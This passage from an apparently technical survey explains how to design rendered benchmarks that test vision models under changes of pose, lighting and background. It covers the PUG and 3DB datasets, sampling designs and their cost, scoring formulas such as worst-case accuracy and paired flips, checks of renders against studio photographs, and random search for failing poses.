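The simplest background is a plain colour, as in Alcorn and colleagues' renders, but it looks unlike most photographs. Leclerc and colleagues instead used 408 environment maps, which are 360-degree photographs with a wide range of brightness. colormass' *HDRI*, a guide to rendering software, compares an environment map to a giant glowing sphere around the object, with each light source shining from its own direction. A single file provides both a realistic background and matching light.

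The method has two drawbacks. First, the mug has no table to stand on or cast a shadow on unless the builder adds one. Second, changing the environment map changes both the background and the lighting, so a drop in accuracy could come from either. A builder can separate them by lighting the mug with one map and showing another behind it, but no camera would record such a mismatch, and the mismatch itself might affect the model's predictions.

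PUG uses 64 modelled worlds, including a desert, a museum and a subway. The effect that Bordes and colleagues attribute to the background is the combined effect of everything that differs between two worlds. They argue that if a network recognizes an elephant on a road but not in a museum, the background must be the cause, because the elephant is the same asset in both pictures. But the lighting seems to change with the place, since two of the worlds are Tokyo by day and Tokyo by night, and the researchers did not remove pictures in which something blocks the view.

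### Factors and ranges

The designer must specify poses as a list of angles or a range. PUG: ImageNet turns each object to six angles about each of the three axes. For yaw they are 0, 45, 135, 180, 225 and 270 degrees, so the set shows an object directly from one side (270 degrees) but not from the other (90 degrees). In PUG: Animals, the camera's yaw is 0, 45, 225 or 315 degrees. If 0 is the front, no image shows an animal directly from the side or from behind, so a network that failed only on those views would not get a lower score.

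The builder also has to turn every asset to face the same way, or an angle of 0 won't always show the front. The assets' sizes need to be matched too. For another of their sets, Bordes and colleagues found that Sketchfab models came at widely different scales, so they resized them all to make their longest edges equal.

Random sampling avoids gaps between fixed angles but can distort the mix of poses. The example in 3DB's *Writing a configuration file* lets rotation about each of three axes range from −3.14 to 3.14 radians, a full circle. Drawing three such angles uniformly does not produce every orientation equally often. Similarly, if the elevation of a camera on a sphere is drawn uniformly from −90 to 90 degrees, a third of the views come from within 30 degrees of straight above or below, although that region makes up only 13 percent of the sphere. Average accuracy then gives too much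 weight to those views. Drawing the sine of the elevation uniformly instead spreads the cameras evenly over the sphere.

A renderer can also be set to produce small changes more often than large ones, instead of spreading them evenly. An example in Imageomics' *config files* for software that renders shells adds normally distributed changes to the lamp's power, the camera's height and the brightness of the surroundings. Most of the resulting images stay close to the standard scene, so a model's average accuracy on them would mainly reflect how well it handles small changes.

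Human vision can also guide the choice of range. *SynDORBench* (2026) asks vision-language models whether a person is present and what the person is doing. It bases its viewing distances on DORI, a standard for how large a person must appear in a camera image for an observer to detect, recognize or identify them. This gives a reason to limit the distance, but builders of pose benchmarks have no such standard for rotation and usually allow a full turn.

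### Choices about light

A renderer can change the strength, colour, direction and number of the lamps separately. A stronger lamp brightens the surfaces it reaches, and a coloured one tints them. Moving a lamp changes where shadows and highlights fall. A second lamp lightens the shadows cast by the first and adds its own.

PUG: ImageNet covers only a small part of this. Its description mentions seven light intensities, but the values listed are colours: white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta and yellow. The six colours other than white are also somewhat dimmer, since each switches off one or two of the three channels. The recorded parameters do not include the direction of the light. Results on this factor are therefore evidence about coloured light, but probably not about shadows.

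Bordes and colleagues rendered the lighting images in an opera house and the pose, size and texture images on salt flats, the plainest of their worlds. A difference between a model's accuracy on lighting and its accuracy on pose could therefore be partly due to the setting. A better baseline for measuring the effect of red light on a mug is the same mug under white light in the opera house.

*Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the place fixed. A virtual camera moves through a house in 102,197 steps and takes ten pictures at each, one under the default light and nine under other environment maps. Pictures from the same step have the same geometry and camera, so only the lighting differs. However, the nine maps change the light's colour, strength and direction all at once.

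*VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025), which tests models that control robots, separates these factors more finely. It uses the lighting settings of *LIBERO-Plus*, including one that turns shadows on or off. A renderer can remove a shadow while keeping the lamp that casts it, which a photographer cannot do, so comparing the images with and without the shadow isolates its effect.

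Builders can save a good deal of rendering because light adds up. If x₁ and x₂ are the images of a scene under lamp 1 alone and lamp 2 alone, the image under both is

x = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the strengths of the lamps relative to the original renders. Two renders thus provide every mixture of brightness, and separate weights for red, green and blue provide the colours too. The formula holds for the raw amounts of light, before the program converts them into ordinary pixel values. A lamp in a new position still needs a new render. *RoboLight* (2026) applies the same principle to real recordings of robots.

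### Which combinations to render

PUG: Animals contains every combination of its factors. It has 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera angles, so the number of images is

70 × 64 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 215,040

Rendering took about an hour on 64 graphics processors (GPUs), each taking roughly a second per image. With a full grid, a researcher can make any comparison among the listed values, such as whether a small elephant is harder to recognize in a forest than on a beach.

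The cost of a full grid multiplies with every new factor. PUG: ImageNet has 724 assets, 64 backgrounds, 7 sizes, 9 textures, 18 object orientations, 18 camera orientations and 7 lights, and its full grid would have contained

724 × 64 × 7 × 9 × 18 × 18 × 7 ≈ 6.6 billion

images. Bordes and colleagues therefore started from a standard scene and changed one factor at a time. That takes 64 images of each asset for the backgrounds, 18 each for the object's and the camera's orientation, 6 for size, 9 for texture and 7 for light, or 122 altogether. The total for 724 assets is 88,328.

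A full grid would exceed 6.6 billion because the 18 orientations vary only one axis at a time, with six angles for each of three axes and the other two axes left at their standard values. Combining the three axes would give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 orientations for the object and as many for the camera, raising the total to about 950 billion.

One-at-a-time sampling cannot reveal an interaction, which occurs when the effect of one factor depends on the value of another. Let f(z, b) be a model's accuracy at zoom z on background b, and let z₀ and b₀ be the standard values. The interaction is

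I = f(z, b) − f(z, b₀) − f(z₀, b) + f(z₀, b₀)

and it is zero if the two losses simply add up. One-at-a-time sampling measures the last three terms but never renders the scene for the first. Suppose a model is right 95 percent of the time in the standard scene, 94 percent when only the zoom changes and 90 percent when only the background does. The natural guess for both changes together is 89 percent, but the true figure could be 20, and none of the rendered images would reveal it.

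Leclerc and colleagues found a case like this with an orange. Their ResNet-18 was generally very accurate at a zoom factor of two, but it failed at that zoom in one environment, a well-lit mountain scene in the late afternoon. They found the failure because they had varied zoom and background together. The environment map also lights the orange, so zoom could be interacting with the light rather than the scenery. Zhao and colleagues' photographs are another reason to expect interactions, since two changes together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

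A builder can test for interactions between two factors without rendering a full grid. PUG: ImageNet has ten factors if each axis of rotation counts separately, and changing every pair of them together would add 5,203 images per asset. The table compares the designs, assuming that each of 64 GPUs renders one image per second and that images have the average file size of the published set.

| Design for PUG: ImageNet's 724 assets | Images | Rendering time | Storage |
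|---|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time (as published) | 88,328 | 23 minutes | 29 gigabytes |
| One factor and every pair | 3.9 million | 17 hours | 1.3 terabytes |
| Full grid with one axis of rotation at a time | 6.6 billion | 3.3 years | 2.2 petabytes |
| Full grid with all axes combined | 950 billion | 470 years | 320 petabytes |

A full grid was clearly infeasible, but a grid of pairs would have taken less than a day. It would still miss failures that need three changes at once, and testing a model on its 3.9 million images would take much more compute than testing it on 88,328. The extra compute seems worthwhile for a benchmark meant to explain failures.

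Random sampling is a third option. 3DB offers both a grid search, where the user sets the number of values per factor, and a random search, where the user sets only the total number of images. With n random settings, the standard error of an accuracy p is √[p(1 − p)/n], however many factors vary. A thousand settings for one asset give a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points when p is one half. Random settings include interactions between factors in their natural proportion, but they are a poor way to find a particular interaction, because few of the thousand images will combine a given zoom with a given background.

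Some benchmarks still vary one factor at a time. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) tests world models, networks that predict how a scene will develop, on a fixed list of single changes, including changes to camera and lighting. *MAPS* (2026), a set of rendered ImageNet objects with nine independent factors, instead lets users render the combinations they need. One example varies background colour and camera azimuth together for a strawberry, and the effect on confidence differs between models.

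### Rendering, realism and control

Renderers differ in how closely they follow the physics of light. Blender can trace the paths of randomly chosen light rays, which reproduces soft shadows and reflections between objects but leaves grain in the image. The grain shrinks with the square root of the number of rays, so halving it takes four times as many rays. 3DB's example configuration makes images 256 pixels wide with 16 ray samples. These settings render quickly, but some networks are sensitive to noise, so a builder should check that the grain is not causing the errors.

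More detailed scenes take much longer to render. Leclerc and colleagues needed about 15 seconds per image for their most complex environment, a model of a real studio that they later used to compare renders with photographs. They still produced around 100 images a second by rendering on many processor cores at once. They chose Blender as a compromise between accuracy and speed, but users can replace it with Mitsuba for greater accuracy or a simpler program for speed.

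Realism also tends to reduce control. *MultiView-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, builds its basic scenes from cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones, so its makers can specify everything in them. A ready-made museum scene like the one in PUG looks far more like a photograph, but somebody else arranged its lamps, walls and exhibits, and PUG's files record the whole scene as a single word.

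*RoboLight* provides real recordings under systematically varied lighting, but describes dense coverage of lighting conditions as costly and often impractical. In a real scene, stray light can also interfere with the planned conditions, and another laboratory can hardly reproduce them exactly, whereas a rendered scene has neither problem.

Imperfect realism matters less when the test compares two renders of the same asset. If a network recognizes a rendered mug upright but not on its side, both images have the same slightly artificial glaze, so the glaze alone cannot explain the difference. This argument fails if the flaws depend on the view. Artists may put little effort into the underside of a model, and a scanner cannot capture the base of an object standing on a table. Badly made undersides, rather than the change in pose, may therefore cause some of the failures on views from below.

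### Recording the parameters

PUG: ImageNet comes with a table of twelve entries per image, which give the world, the asset and its label, the object's three rotations and size, the camera's three rotations, the texture and the colour of the light. Researchers can use the table to sort results by factor, but they can't render the same image again from it because it omits the positions of the object, camera and lamps.

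Three rotation angles are also ambiguous on their own. Tipping a mug forwards by 90 degrees and then turning it about the vertical axis leaves it in a different position from doing the same two rotations in the opposite order. A matrix avoids the problem. *Ultimate3D* (2026), a project that renders training images for vision-language models, defines the pose of an object relative to the camera as

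T = C⁻¹·O

where O is a matrix for the object's position and rotation in the world, and C is the same for the camera. The matrix T stays the same if object and camera move together, so it describes the relative view and nothing else. The lamps need matrices of their own, since moving object and camera together does change how the light falls.

3DB saves the model's prediction with the settings of every control, and it can also save a map that links each pixel to a point on the object's surface. Leclerc and colleagues used these maps to compute a network's accuracy on images where a given part of an object was visible, which is how they noticed the problem with the inside of the mug. In the dashboard, the user assigns two controls to the axes of a heat map and either fixes the others or averages over them. If the two controls interact, a cell may be much darker or lighter than expected from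 the rest of its row and column.

Software errors can make the record wrong. Blender keeps a scene in memory between renders, so a control that moves a mug ten centimetres would leave it twenty centimetres from its starting point the second time if nothing reset it. 3DB's *Adding Custom Controls* therefore has programmers write a second function that undoes each change, so every render starts from the same state.

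### Discarding unfair images

Some images will be unusable even if every step works as intended, because a wall hides the object or the asset looks wrong. Bordes and colleagues chose their assets by hand, yet they report that the quality of the Sketchfab models in PUG: ImageNet varies significantly.

Occlusion is the easier problem because a renderer can identify which pixels belong to the object. A builder can render each setting twice, once normally and once with only the object, and count the object's pixels in each render. Dividing the first count by the second gives the visible share of the object, and the builder could drop every image where that share is below, say, 50 percent. This doubles the number of renders, though the second can be quick and crude.

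The *MAPS* paper points out that a distorted or ambiguous mesh can make a model look sensitive to pose when the mesh is at fault, and that inspecting meshes by eye does not guarantee that standard vision models will recognize them. Leclerc and colleagues checked their objects by first rendering each one in an easy pose on a white background. Their ResNet-18 correctly classified every image of the baseball and the lemon, but only 17.5 percent of the bowl images and 13.4 percent of the mug images. On ImageNet photographs, it scored 84 percent for bowls and 42 percent for mugs. They still used this mug in their test of all 408 environments. The failures in that test are weak evidence about the effect of backgrounds, because the network usually misclassified the mug on white too.

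Bordes and colleagues applied a looser test to whole categories. A ResNet-101 recognized every category in PUG: ImageNet at least once, except submarines, shirts and magnifying glasses. They infer that failures in the other categories are probably due to the changed factors. But under this rule, a category can pass because of one good asset even if several others are bad, and the locomotives passed with an accuracy of 0.31 percent, equivalent to one correct image in 320. Requiring each asset to pass in its standard scene would be a better rule.

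Any check that relies on a classifier also removes the objects that are hard for that classifier, which makes the benchmark easier for it and for similar networks. Human judges avoid this problem, but they are slow. If three people each looked at all 88,328 images in PUG: ImageNet for five seconds per image, the work would take 368 person-hours, so a builder would more likely have them check every asset once and then a random sample of the images.

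## Scoring a model and checking the score against photographs

After removing the unfair images, a researcher runs the model on the remaining renders and marks each answer right or wrong. The results form a grid with a row for every object and a column for every scene setting. Different ways of turning this grid into a single score can give very different impressions of the same model. The score also needs checking against photographs, because the model may fail on a render for reasons unrelated to pose or lighting.

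### Formulas for the main scores

Let N be the number of objects and M the number of scene settings, and let c(i, j) be 1 if the model names object i correctly under setting j and 0 otherwise. Average-case accuracy is the share of all renders that the model gets right:

A = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(i, j) / (N·M)

This version gives every setting equal weight. If some settings are more common in the world than others, a researcher can weight them accordingly.

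Worst-case accuracy is the share of objects that the model gets right under every setting:

W = Σᵢ minⱼ c(i, j) / N

The minimum for an object is 1 only if all M of its renders are right, so a single error costs the whole object.

The other two scores use the canonical view under ordinary light as a reference. If that is setting 1, the model's accuracy there is C = Σᵢ c(i, 1) / N. The drop from the canonical view is

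D = C − A

and accuracy on only the objects recognized in that view is

R = Σᵢ [c(i, 1) · Σⱼ c(i, j)] / [M · Σᵢ c(i, 1)]

The factor c(i, 1) excludes every object that the model missed in the canonical view, so R measures how often the model still recognizes the objects it recognized in that view.

*DynaMath* (2024), a test of mathematical reasoning from images, reports average-case accuracy, worst-case accuracy and the ratio between them on 501 questions with 10 variants each. It also repeats the same variant several times to measure how consistent a model's answers are. This check is important for language models, which may answer the same picture differently from one run to the next. If a model errs at random on 2 percent of renders, regardless of pose, it has a 62 percent chance (0.98²⁴) of naming an object correctly in all of 24 renders, and a less than 1 percent chance in all of 240.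 A researcher can measure the effect of these random errors by running the canonical render 24 times and counting the objects that the model names correctly every time. The drop from that count to the count over 24 varied renders is due to pose and lighting.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a researcher renders 10 objects from 8 azimuths under 3 lights, which makes 24 renders per object and 240 in total. One of each object's 24 renders shows the canonical view under ordinary light.

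| Object | Canonical view | Correct renders out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | right | 24 |
| Banana | right | 24 |
| Lemon | right | 23 |
| Teapot | right | 22 |
| Shoe | right | 21 |
| Hammer | right | 20 |
| Drill | right | 18 |
| Chair | right | 15 |
| Mug | wrong | 9 |
| Bowl | wrong | 4 |

The model gets 180 of the 240 renders right, so its average-case accuracy is 75 percent. Only the ball and the banana are classified correctly in all 24 renders of each, so its worst-case accuracy is 20 percent.

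The model recognizes 8 of the 10 objects in the canonical view, or 80 percent, so the drop is only 5 points. A reader who saw just this number would conclude that turning the objects and moving the lights hardly matters. But for the eight objects recognized in the canonical view, accuracy falls from 100 percent to 167/192, or 87 percent. The mug and the bowl meanwhile rise from 0 to 13/48, or 27 percent, and their gain hides much of the other objects' loss. (The canonical render is among the 24, which slightly flatters the 87 percent. Leaving it out gives 86.4 percent.)

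Worst-case accuracy also has a weakness, because it gives the lemon, with one error, the same score as the bowl, with twenty. *MInfoVisQA* (2026), which asks models about charts and tables in 24 languages, suggests a way to separate such cases. It reports how many questions a model gets right in at least one language and how many in all 24, and the models' ranking changes with the number of languages required. In the invented example, the model gets every object right in at least 1 render, 80 percent of them in at least 12, 60 percent in at least 20 and 20 percent in all 24. On a curve of these shares for 1 to 24 renders, the last point is worst-case accuracy and the average of all 24 points is average-case accuracy.

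Some papers use "worst case" for something milder. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) altered test pictures in 133 ways and reported the largest drop in accuracy from any one alteration. This uses the one setting that is worst for the whole set of images, whereas W uses the worst setting for each object. Accuracy in the single worst setting can never be lower than W, and it is usually much higher. In the example it could be anywhere from 20 to 70 percent, so readers need to check which version a paper uses before they compare figures.

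Ten objects are also too few for a precise estimate. Because renders of the same object are correlated, the standard error of the 75 percent score is 8.9 points. It would be 2.8 points if the 240 renders were independent. For the worst-case score, 2 out of 10 is compatible with a true value between about 3 and 56 percent.

### Comparing the same object before and after a change

The mug and the bowl are examples of a general problem, which is that a drop in accuracy is a difference between two kinds of change. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, analyse it by matching a network's answer on each original image with its answer on the altered version. Every pair then belongs to one of five groups:

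| Share of pairs | Original image | Altered image |
|---|---|---|
| k, retained correctness | right | right |
| h, harmful flip | right | wrong |
| r, correction | wrong | right |
| s, persistent error | wrong | the same wrong answer |
| w, changed error | wrong | a different wrong answer |

Accuracy is h + k before the change and r + k after it, so the drop is

(h + k) − (r + k) = h − r

If 12 percent of answers flip from right to wrong and another 12 percent flip from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same, although the change affected 24 percent of the objects. In the invented example, h (right to wrong) is 25/240, or 10.4 percent, and r (wrong to right) is 13/240, or 5.4 percent, so accuracy drops by 5 points.

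The two accuracies alone don't determine h and r. If a₀ and a₁ are the accuracies before and after the change, k can be as low as a₀ + a₁ − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and as high as the smaller accuracy. With accuracies of 80 and 75 percent, the share of harmful flips could be anywhere from 5 to 25 percent.

Altering a picture sometimes corrects a model's wrong answer. Saxena and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with ten possible answers each. Averaged over the 133 alterations, the model scored about half a point higher on the altered pictures than on the originals. Damaging the pictures can't have made them more informative in general, so many of these corrections are probably lucky guesses. If so, some of the model's correct answers on the originals were lucky too, and losing them isn't evidence that the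 model is sensitive to the alteration.

Harmless changes to an image can change a model's answer even when its overall accuracy is high. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) found this in recent vision-language models after subtle shifts in exposure, the closest of these tests to a change of lighting. In one example, two written answers were identical until one said "a new task" and the other said "another task", and they went on to predict different actions. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) found that a substantial fraction of answers changed under at least one small shift of the image or rewording of the question, including for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Stability can't replace accuracy as a measure, because a model that calls the mug a bucket in every render is stable but wrong.

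Pairing also makes the estimate of the drop more precise. With n pairs, its standard error is

√{[h + r − (h − r)²] / n}

For 1,000 paired objects with 7 percent harmful flips and 2 percent corrections, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 0.9 points. For two separate sets of 1,000 objects, with accuracies of 80 and 75 percent, it would be 1.9 points. In this case, a researcher without pairs would need about four times as many objects for the same precision.

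The five groups don't distinguish some failures that matter for systems that act only when their confidence is high enough. Wei and colleagues give an example with two images of the same category and a confidence threshold of 0.8. The network classifies both originals correctly, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6. It classifies one altered version correctly, at 0.6, and the other incorrectly, at 0.8. The error may have come from the image originally at 0.9, or it may have come from the image at 0.6, while the other only lost confidence. Both possibilities give one harmful flip and one retained correct answer, but the first is worse for a robot that had been acting on the correct answer.

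The remedy is to publish the model's answer and confidence for each image, along with the object and scene setting. Readers can then easily pair each rendered image with the canonical view of the same asset. Such pairing is impossible between ObjectNet and ImageNet, which show different objects, and within OOD-CV, whose photographs of unusual poses have no counterparts showing the same objects in ordinary poses.

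### A clean baseline for every asset

The paired image in the canonical view is also needed to distinguish a hard pose from a bad asset. For eight of the 16 categories used by Leclerc and colleagues, the table compares the results of their white-background check with the ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet photographs.

| Category | Easy renders (%) | ImageNet photographs (%) | Difference (points) |
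|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 100.0 | 66.0 | +34.0 |
| Lemon | 100.0 | 76.0 | +24.0 |
| Drill | 63.3 | 40.0 | +23.3 |
| Banana | 96.8 | 82.0 | +14.8 |
| Golf ball | 95.0 | 82.0 | +13.0 |
| Hammer | 65.6 | 54.0 | +11.6 |
| Mug | 13.4 | 42.0 | −28.6 |
| Bowl | 17.5 | 84.0 | −66.5 |

The renders score 69 percent on average and the photographs 66, but these averages hide possible problems with the mug and bowl assets. An easy render should be easier than a typical photograph, which may contain clutter. This holds for six of the categories but not for the mug and the bowl. The network has trouble with those two before anyone turns the object or moves a light, so their low scores in a pose test may come from the assets.

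An asset with a low baseline distorts the drop in accuracy as well as the average. If the network's accuracy on the mug fell from 13.4 percent to 5 percent in some odd pose, the drop would be only 8.4 points. If its accuracy on the baseball fell from 100 to 60 percent, the drop would be 40 points, even though the network would have kept three fifths of its accuracy on the baseball and less than two fifths on the mug.

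Accuracy on recognized objects, R, avoids this problem but introduces two others. One is that objects can be selected by luck. Suppose the network gets an object right in 60 percent of renders, whatever the pose. If the single canonical render happens to be right, the object enters the calculation with a baseline of 100 percent, and its accuracy seems to fall by 40 points when the pose changes. A builder can prevent this by making two batches of canonical renders with slightly different backgrounds, using the first to choose the objects and the second to measure the baseline.

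The other problem is that a weak model can have a higher R than a strong one. The weak model may recognize only the 40 easiest objects in the canonical view, while the strong one recognizes 90, including many that are hard to recognize from any angle. Comparing the two on the objects that both recognize is fairer, as long as the paper also reports how many objects that leaves.

Models that choose between listed answers need a further baseline, since they can score well without the image. Saxena and colleagues removed the images and called the resulting loss of accuracy the visual gain. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 88.4 percent on MMBench, a set of questions about everyday images, and 40.2 percent without them, a visual gain of 48.2 points. On MMMU-Pro its accuracy fell from 31.5 to 24.4 percent, a gain of 7.1 points. The most harmful alteration lowered its accuracy by 26.3 points on MMBench and 7.4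 on MMMU-Pro. The MMMU-Pro loss is smaller in points, but it is slightly more than the entire visual gain on that benchmark, while the MMBench loss is 55 percent of the gain there. The MMMU-Pro comparison is quite uncertain because the sample had only 532 questions. Still, a pose benchmark that uses multiple-choice questions should include the test without images.

### Rebuilding renders in a real room

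A network with a good baseline can recognize an asset, but it might still fail on a turned mug because of a flaw in the render that a photograph wouldn't have. To test this, Leclerc and colleagues built a 3D model of a real studio room, copying the geometry and materials from reference pictures and the light with a high-resolution environment map. They then rendered 3D models of real objects in a range of realistic positions and orientations, and ran the same ResNet-18 on the images.

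For each object they chose ten renders, five that the network got right and five it got wrong, and rebuilt all ten in the room. They first put the object roughly in place. A phone app then laid a translucent copy of the render, or just its edges, over the camera's view, and they adjusted the object until the two lined up. They took the photographs with a handheld iPhone 12 Pro.

The network was right on both the render and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85 percent of cases. Half of the chosen renders were failures, so agreement would have been 50 percent if the results on the photographs were unrelated to those on the renders. The observed agreement was therefore 70 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This is good evidence that most of the failures were not artefacts of rendering.

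An agreement of 85 percent still leaves room for large errors in a score. If the rate is the same for right and wrong answers, a network with 90 percent accuracy on renders would get

0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78

or 78 percent of the matching photographs right, and one with 20 percent on renders would get 29 percent. The order of the two networks is unchanged, but a difference of 70 points has become 49. The calculation also assumes that the chosen renders were typical. If the researchers picked particularly clear failures and successes, agreement on the rest would be lower.

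The renderer may not cause all of the disagreement. The researchers acknowledge that they rebuilt the scenes imperfectly, and Madan and colleagues found that moving a virtual camera slightly can turn a correct answer into an error. A model might therefore sometimes get one photograph of a mug right and another, taken a centimetre away, wrong. The researchers could have measured this by photographing each scene twice, taking the object away and putting it back in between. If the model's results on the two sets of photographs agreed only 90 percent of the time, 85 percent agreement between renders and photographs would be close to the best possible.

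Agreement was higher for objects with simple, non-metallic materials, such as the bowl, the mug and the sandal, than for the hammer and the drill. This makes sense, because the appearance of metal depends heavily on what it reflects. But each object had only ten scenes, and an object with 8 agreements out of 10 could have a true rate from about 44 to 97 percent. The difference between materials is therefore a reasonable hypothesis that needs a larger test. Leclerc and colleagues are similarly cautious about whether better textures would increase agreement.

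Renders of the bowl and the mug agreed well with photographs in the studio, although the network did badly on their easy renders. The researchers deliberately selected equal numbers of successes and failures, so the test can't show whether the bowl's asset makes failures more common than they would be for typical bowls. The real bowl may also be an unusual one that the network struggles with in photographs, in which case the asset is accurate but the bowl is a poor representative of its category.

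The test covered one network, one room and one lighting set-up. The objects moved while the light stayed the same, so the 85 percent figure is evidence about pose and only indirectly about lighting. A pair also counts as agreeing whenever both answers are wrong, even if the network calls the rendered mug a bucket and the real one a lamp. Wei and colleagues' distinction between persistent and changed errors would help here, because a repeated wrong label is stronger evidence that the same feature of the scene caused both failures.

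The test also does not cover failures found by a search that tries to make a network fail. Leclerc and colleagues say their work mainly concerns average-case robustness. A search can exploit a flaw in the renderer, so results on renders and photographs might agree less often for the failures it finds. However, in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) misled vision-language models with generated 3D changes to photographed objects, and they report that the failures also occur when the scenes are physically reproduced.

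### How far renders are from photographs

Later comparisons of synthetic and real images mostly find a gap, but its size depends on the task. *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026) trained detectors for industrial parts entirely on renders and tested them on real images. For the two best models, average precision was 4 to 7 points lower on real images than on held-out renders when a predicted box had to overlap the true one by at least half, and 14 to 16 points lower on a measure that also includes much stricter overlaps. Renders thus seem to be a better guide to whether a model finds an object than to how precisely it locates it. Adding one to five real images to the training data reduced the gap, which suggests that it came partly from the detectors adapting to the look of the renders. A classifier trained on photographs hasn't adapted to renders in this way, so these figures don't carry over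 directly to a benchmark like PUG or 3DB.

Two tests of models built for general use are closer to that situation. *What's in Common?* (2025) found that multimodal models generally did worse on synthetic scenes than on real ones of similar complexity. But its synthetic scenes also had rarer backgrounds and odd proportions, such as a rubber duck the size of a remote control, so the rendering may not be the cause. *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (2025) compared models' descriptions of streets with people's, using 50 photographs and 50 photorealistic synthetic scenes. Agreement was slightly lower on the synthetic scenes for every model, but the ranking of the models did not change. Unlike the studio test, neither comparison matched each synthetic image with a photograph of the same scene.

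A benchmark can still be useful when its renders visibly differ from photographs. It matters whether the difference affects a model's answers, and looking at the images can't settle that. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) had image generators recreate 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears from written descriptions. A neural network could very easily tell the copies from the originals, even when people could not. In principle, a classifier that can tell them apart could do well on one kind and badly on the other, and synthetic tests alone wouldn't reveal it. Yet among the classifiers in the experiment, all trained on synthetic images, error on synthetic images was at least a rough guide to error on real ones.

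Several groups nevertheless try to measure realism, which takes less work than rebuilding scenes. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) used six programs to add fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 photographs of roads on clear days. Three vision-language models judged whether each result was convincing and still showed the same scene. The best generative editor had about 3.6 times the acceptance rate of the best rule-based program. Fog was the easiest condition to imitate, while night remained difficult. The difficulty with night fits the earlier argument about pixel edits, because turning day into night changes the light sources throughout the scene.

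The three judges also rejected some real photographs of bad weather. An acceptance rate therefore means little without the rate for real photographs, which acts as a practical ceiling. The judges need checking too, because no people rated the images and two of the three judges came from OpenAI and Google, whose image editors were among the programs tested.

As a second measure, Ruck and colleagues used the image encoders CLIP and DINOv3 to turn each picture into a list of numbers z, and computed how far it lay from real photographs of the same weather. They used a variant of the Mahalanobis distance, whose standard form is

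d² = (z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ)

where μ is the average of the real photographs and S describes how they vary around it. A deviation counts for less in a direction in which real photographs vary a great deal.

If the builder of a pose benchmark used this measure to discard images far from the reference photographs, they would remove the poses that the benchmark is meant to test. Few people photograph a bus lying on its roof, so even a perfect render of one would have a large distance. It would be safer to apply the measure to canonical views, which have plenty of photographs for comparison, and to check unusual poses against photographs of real objects. Collections such as CO3D, which show real objects from many sides, can supply some of these photographs.

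Rebuilding scenes by hand is slow, so it helps to know which ones to rebuild. Wei and colleagues studied a similar choice with 44 classifiers and photographs of images shown on a screen or printed on paper. For each image that a classifier got right, they averaged its confidence in the correct label over 18 digitally corrupted copies, then ranked the images from least to most confident. The first 20 percent of the ranking contained 67 percent of the failures on mildly altered screen photographs and 45 percent of those on mildly altered prints. When they ranked the images by confidence on the clean image alone, the figures were 58 and 36 percent. Most of the benefit of averaging disappeared when they gave each image the score of another image from the same category, so the ranking depended on the particular image as well as the category. For the most extreme print conditions, ranking by average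 confidence was hardly better than chance.

Nobody seems to have tried this with changes in pose, but the method would be easy to adapt. A researcher could rank assets by the network's average confidence over many rendered poses and photograph the riskiest ones in the studio first. Some randomly chosen scenes should be photographed too, because using only the riskiest scenes would greatly overestimate how often the network fails.

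## Searching for the poses and lights that fail

Worst-case accuracy depends on the worst setting for each object, which a fixed grid of renders can easily miss. Researchers therefore search for it, often using the model's results on earlier renders to choose the next ones. In the notation used for rendering, the problem is to

maximize L(f(R(o, p, c, l, b)), y) over all permitted p, c and l

where f is the model, y is the correct label and L is the loss, a number that rises as the model's confidence in y falls. A common choice is L = −log P(y), where P(y) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The loss is more useful to a search than a list of right and wrong answers because it changes gradually. If turning a mug by ten degrees lowers the model's confidence from 90 to 60 percent, turning it further in the same direction is a sensible next step, although both answers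 were right.

An untargeted search accepts any wrong answer, while a targeted search looks for a particular one, for example, a pose in which the model classifies a school bus as a canoe.

### What random sampling finds

The simplest method is to draw settings at random and keep the ones that fail. If a share q of the permitted settings fails, the chance that n independent draws include at least one failure is

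1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 1 percent of an object's settings fail, 100 random draws have a 63 percent chance of including at least one failure, so the object would look perfect more than a third of the time. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes 299 draws, or about 30,000 if only one setting in 10,000 fails. Even after 100 draws without a failure, about 3 percent of settings could still fail.

Failures were so common that Alcorn and colleagues needed only random sampling for their main result. They bought about 100 3D models and kept the best 30, one for each of 30 ImageNet categories they considered relevant to traffic, from school buses to umbrellas. The network they attacked, Google's Inception-v3, correctly classified 83 percent of ordinary upright views of these objects, compared with 77 percent of ImageNet photographs, so the 3D models themselves were not causing the failures.

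They then rendered each object in a million random poses under each of three lighting levels (bright, medium and dark), for a total of three million images per object. The object could turn by any angle about all three axes, but its centre had to stay in the frame. Inception-v3 got 3.09 percent of the images right for the median object. Accuracy ranged from 0.29 percent for the jeep to 49.88 percent for the umbrella, and the mean across the 30 objects, which corresponds to average-case accuracy, was 7.1 percent. In a separate test, the network misclassified only 4 or 5 percent of the renders of three footballs, which look similar from every side.

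The network remained inaccurate when the lighting level changed. For the median object, the largest difference in accuracy between two levels was 2.29 percentage points, which is small in absolute terms but large relative to an accuracy of 3.09 percent. The directional light always pointed straight down, so the experiment tested the light's brightness but not its direction.

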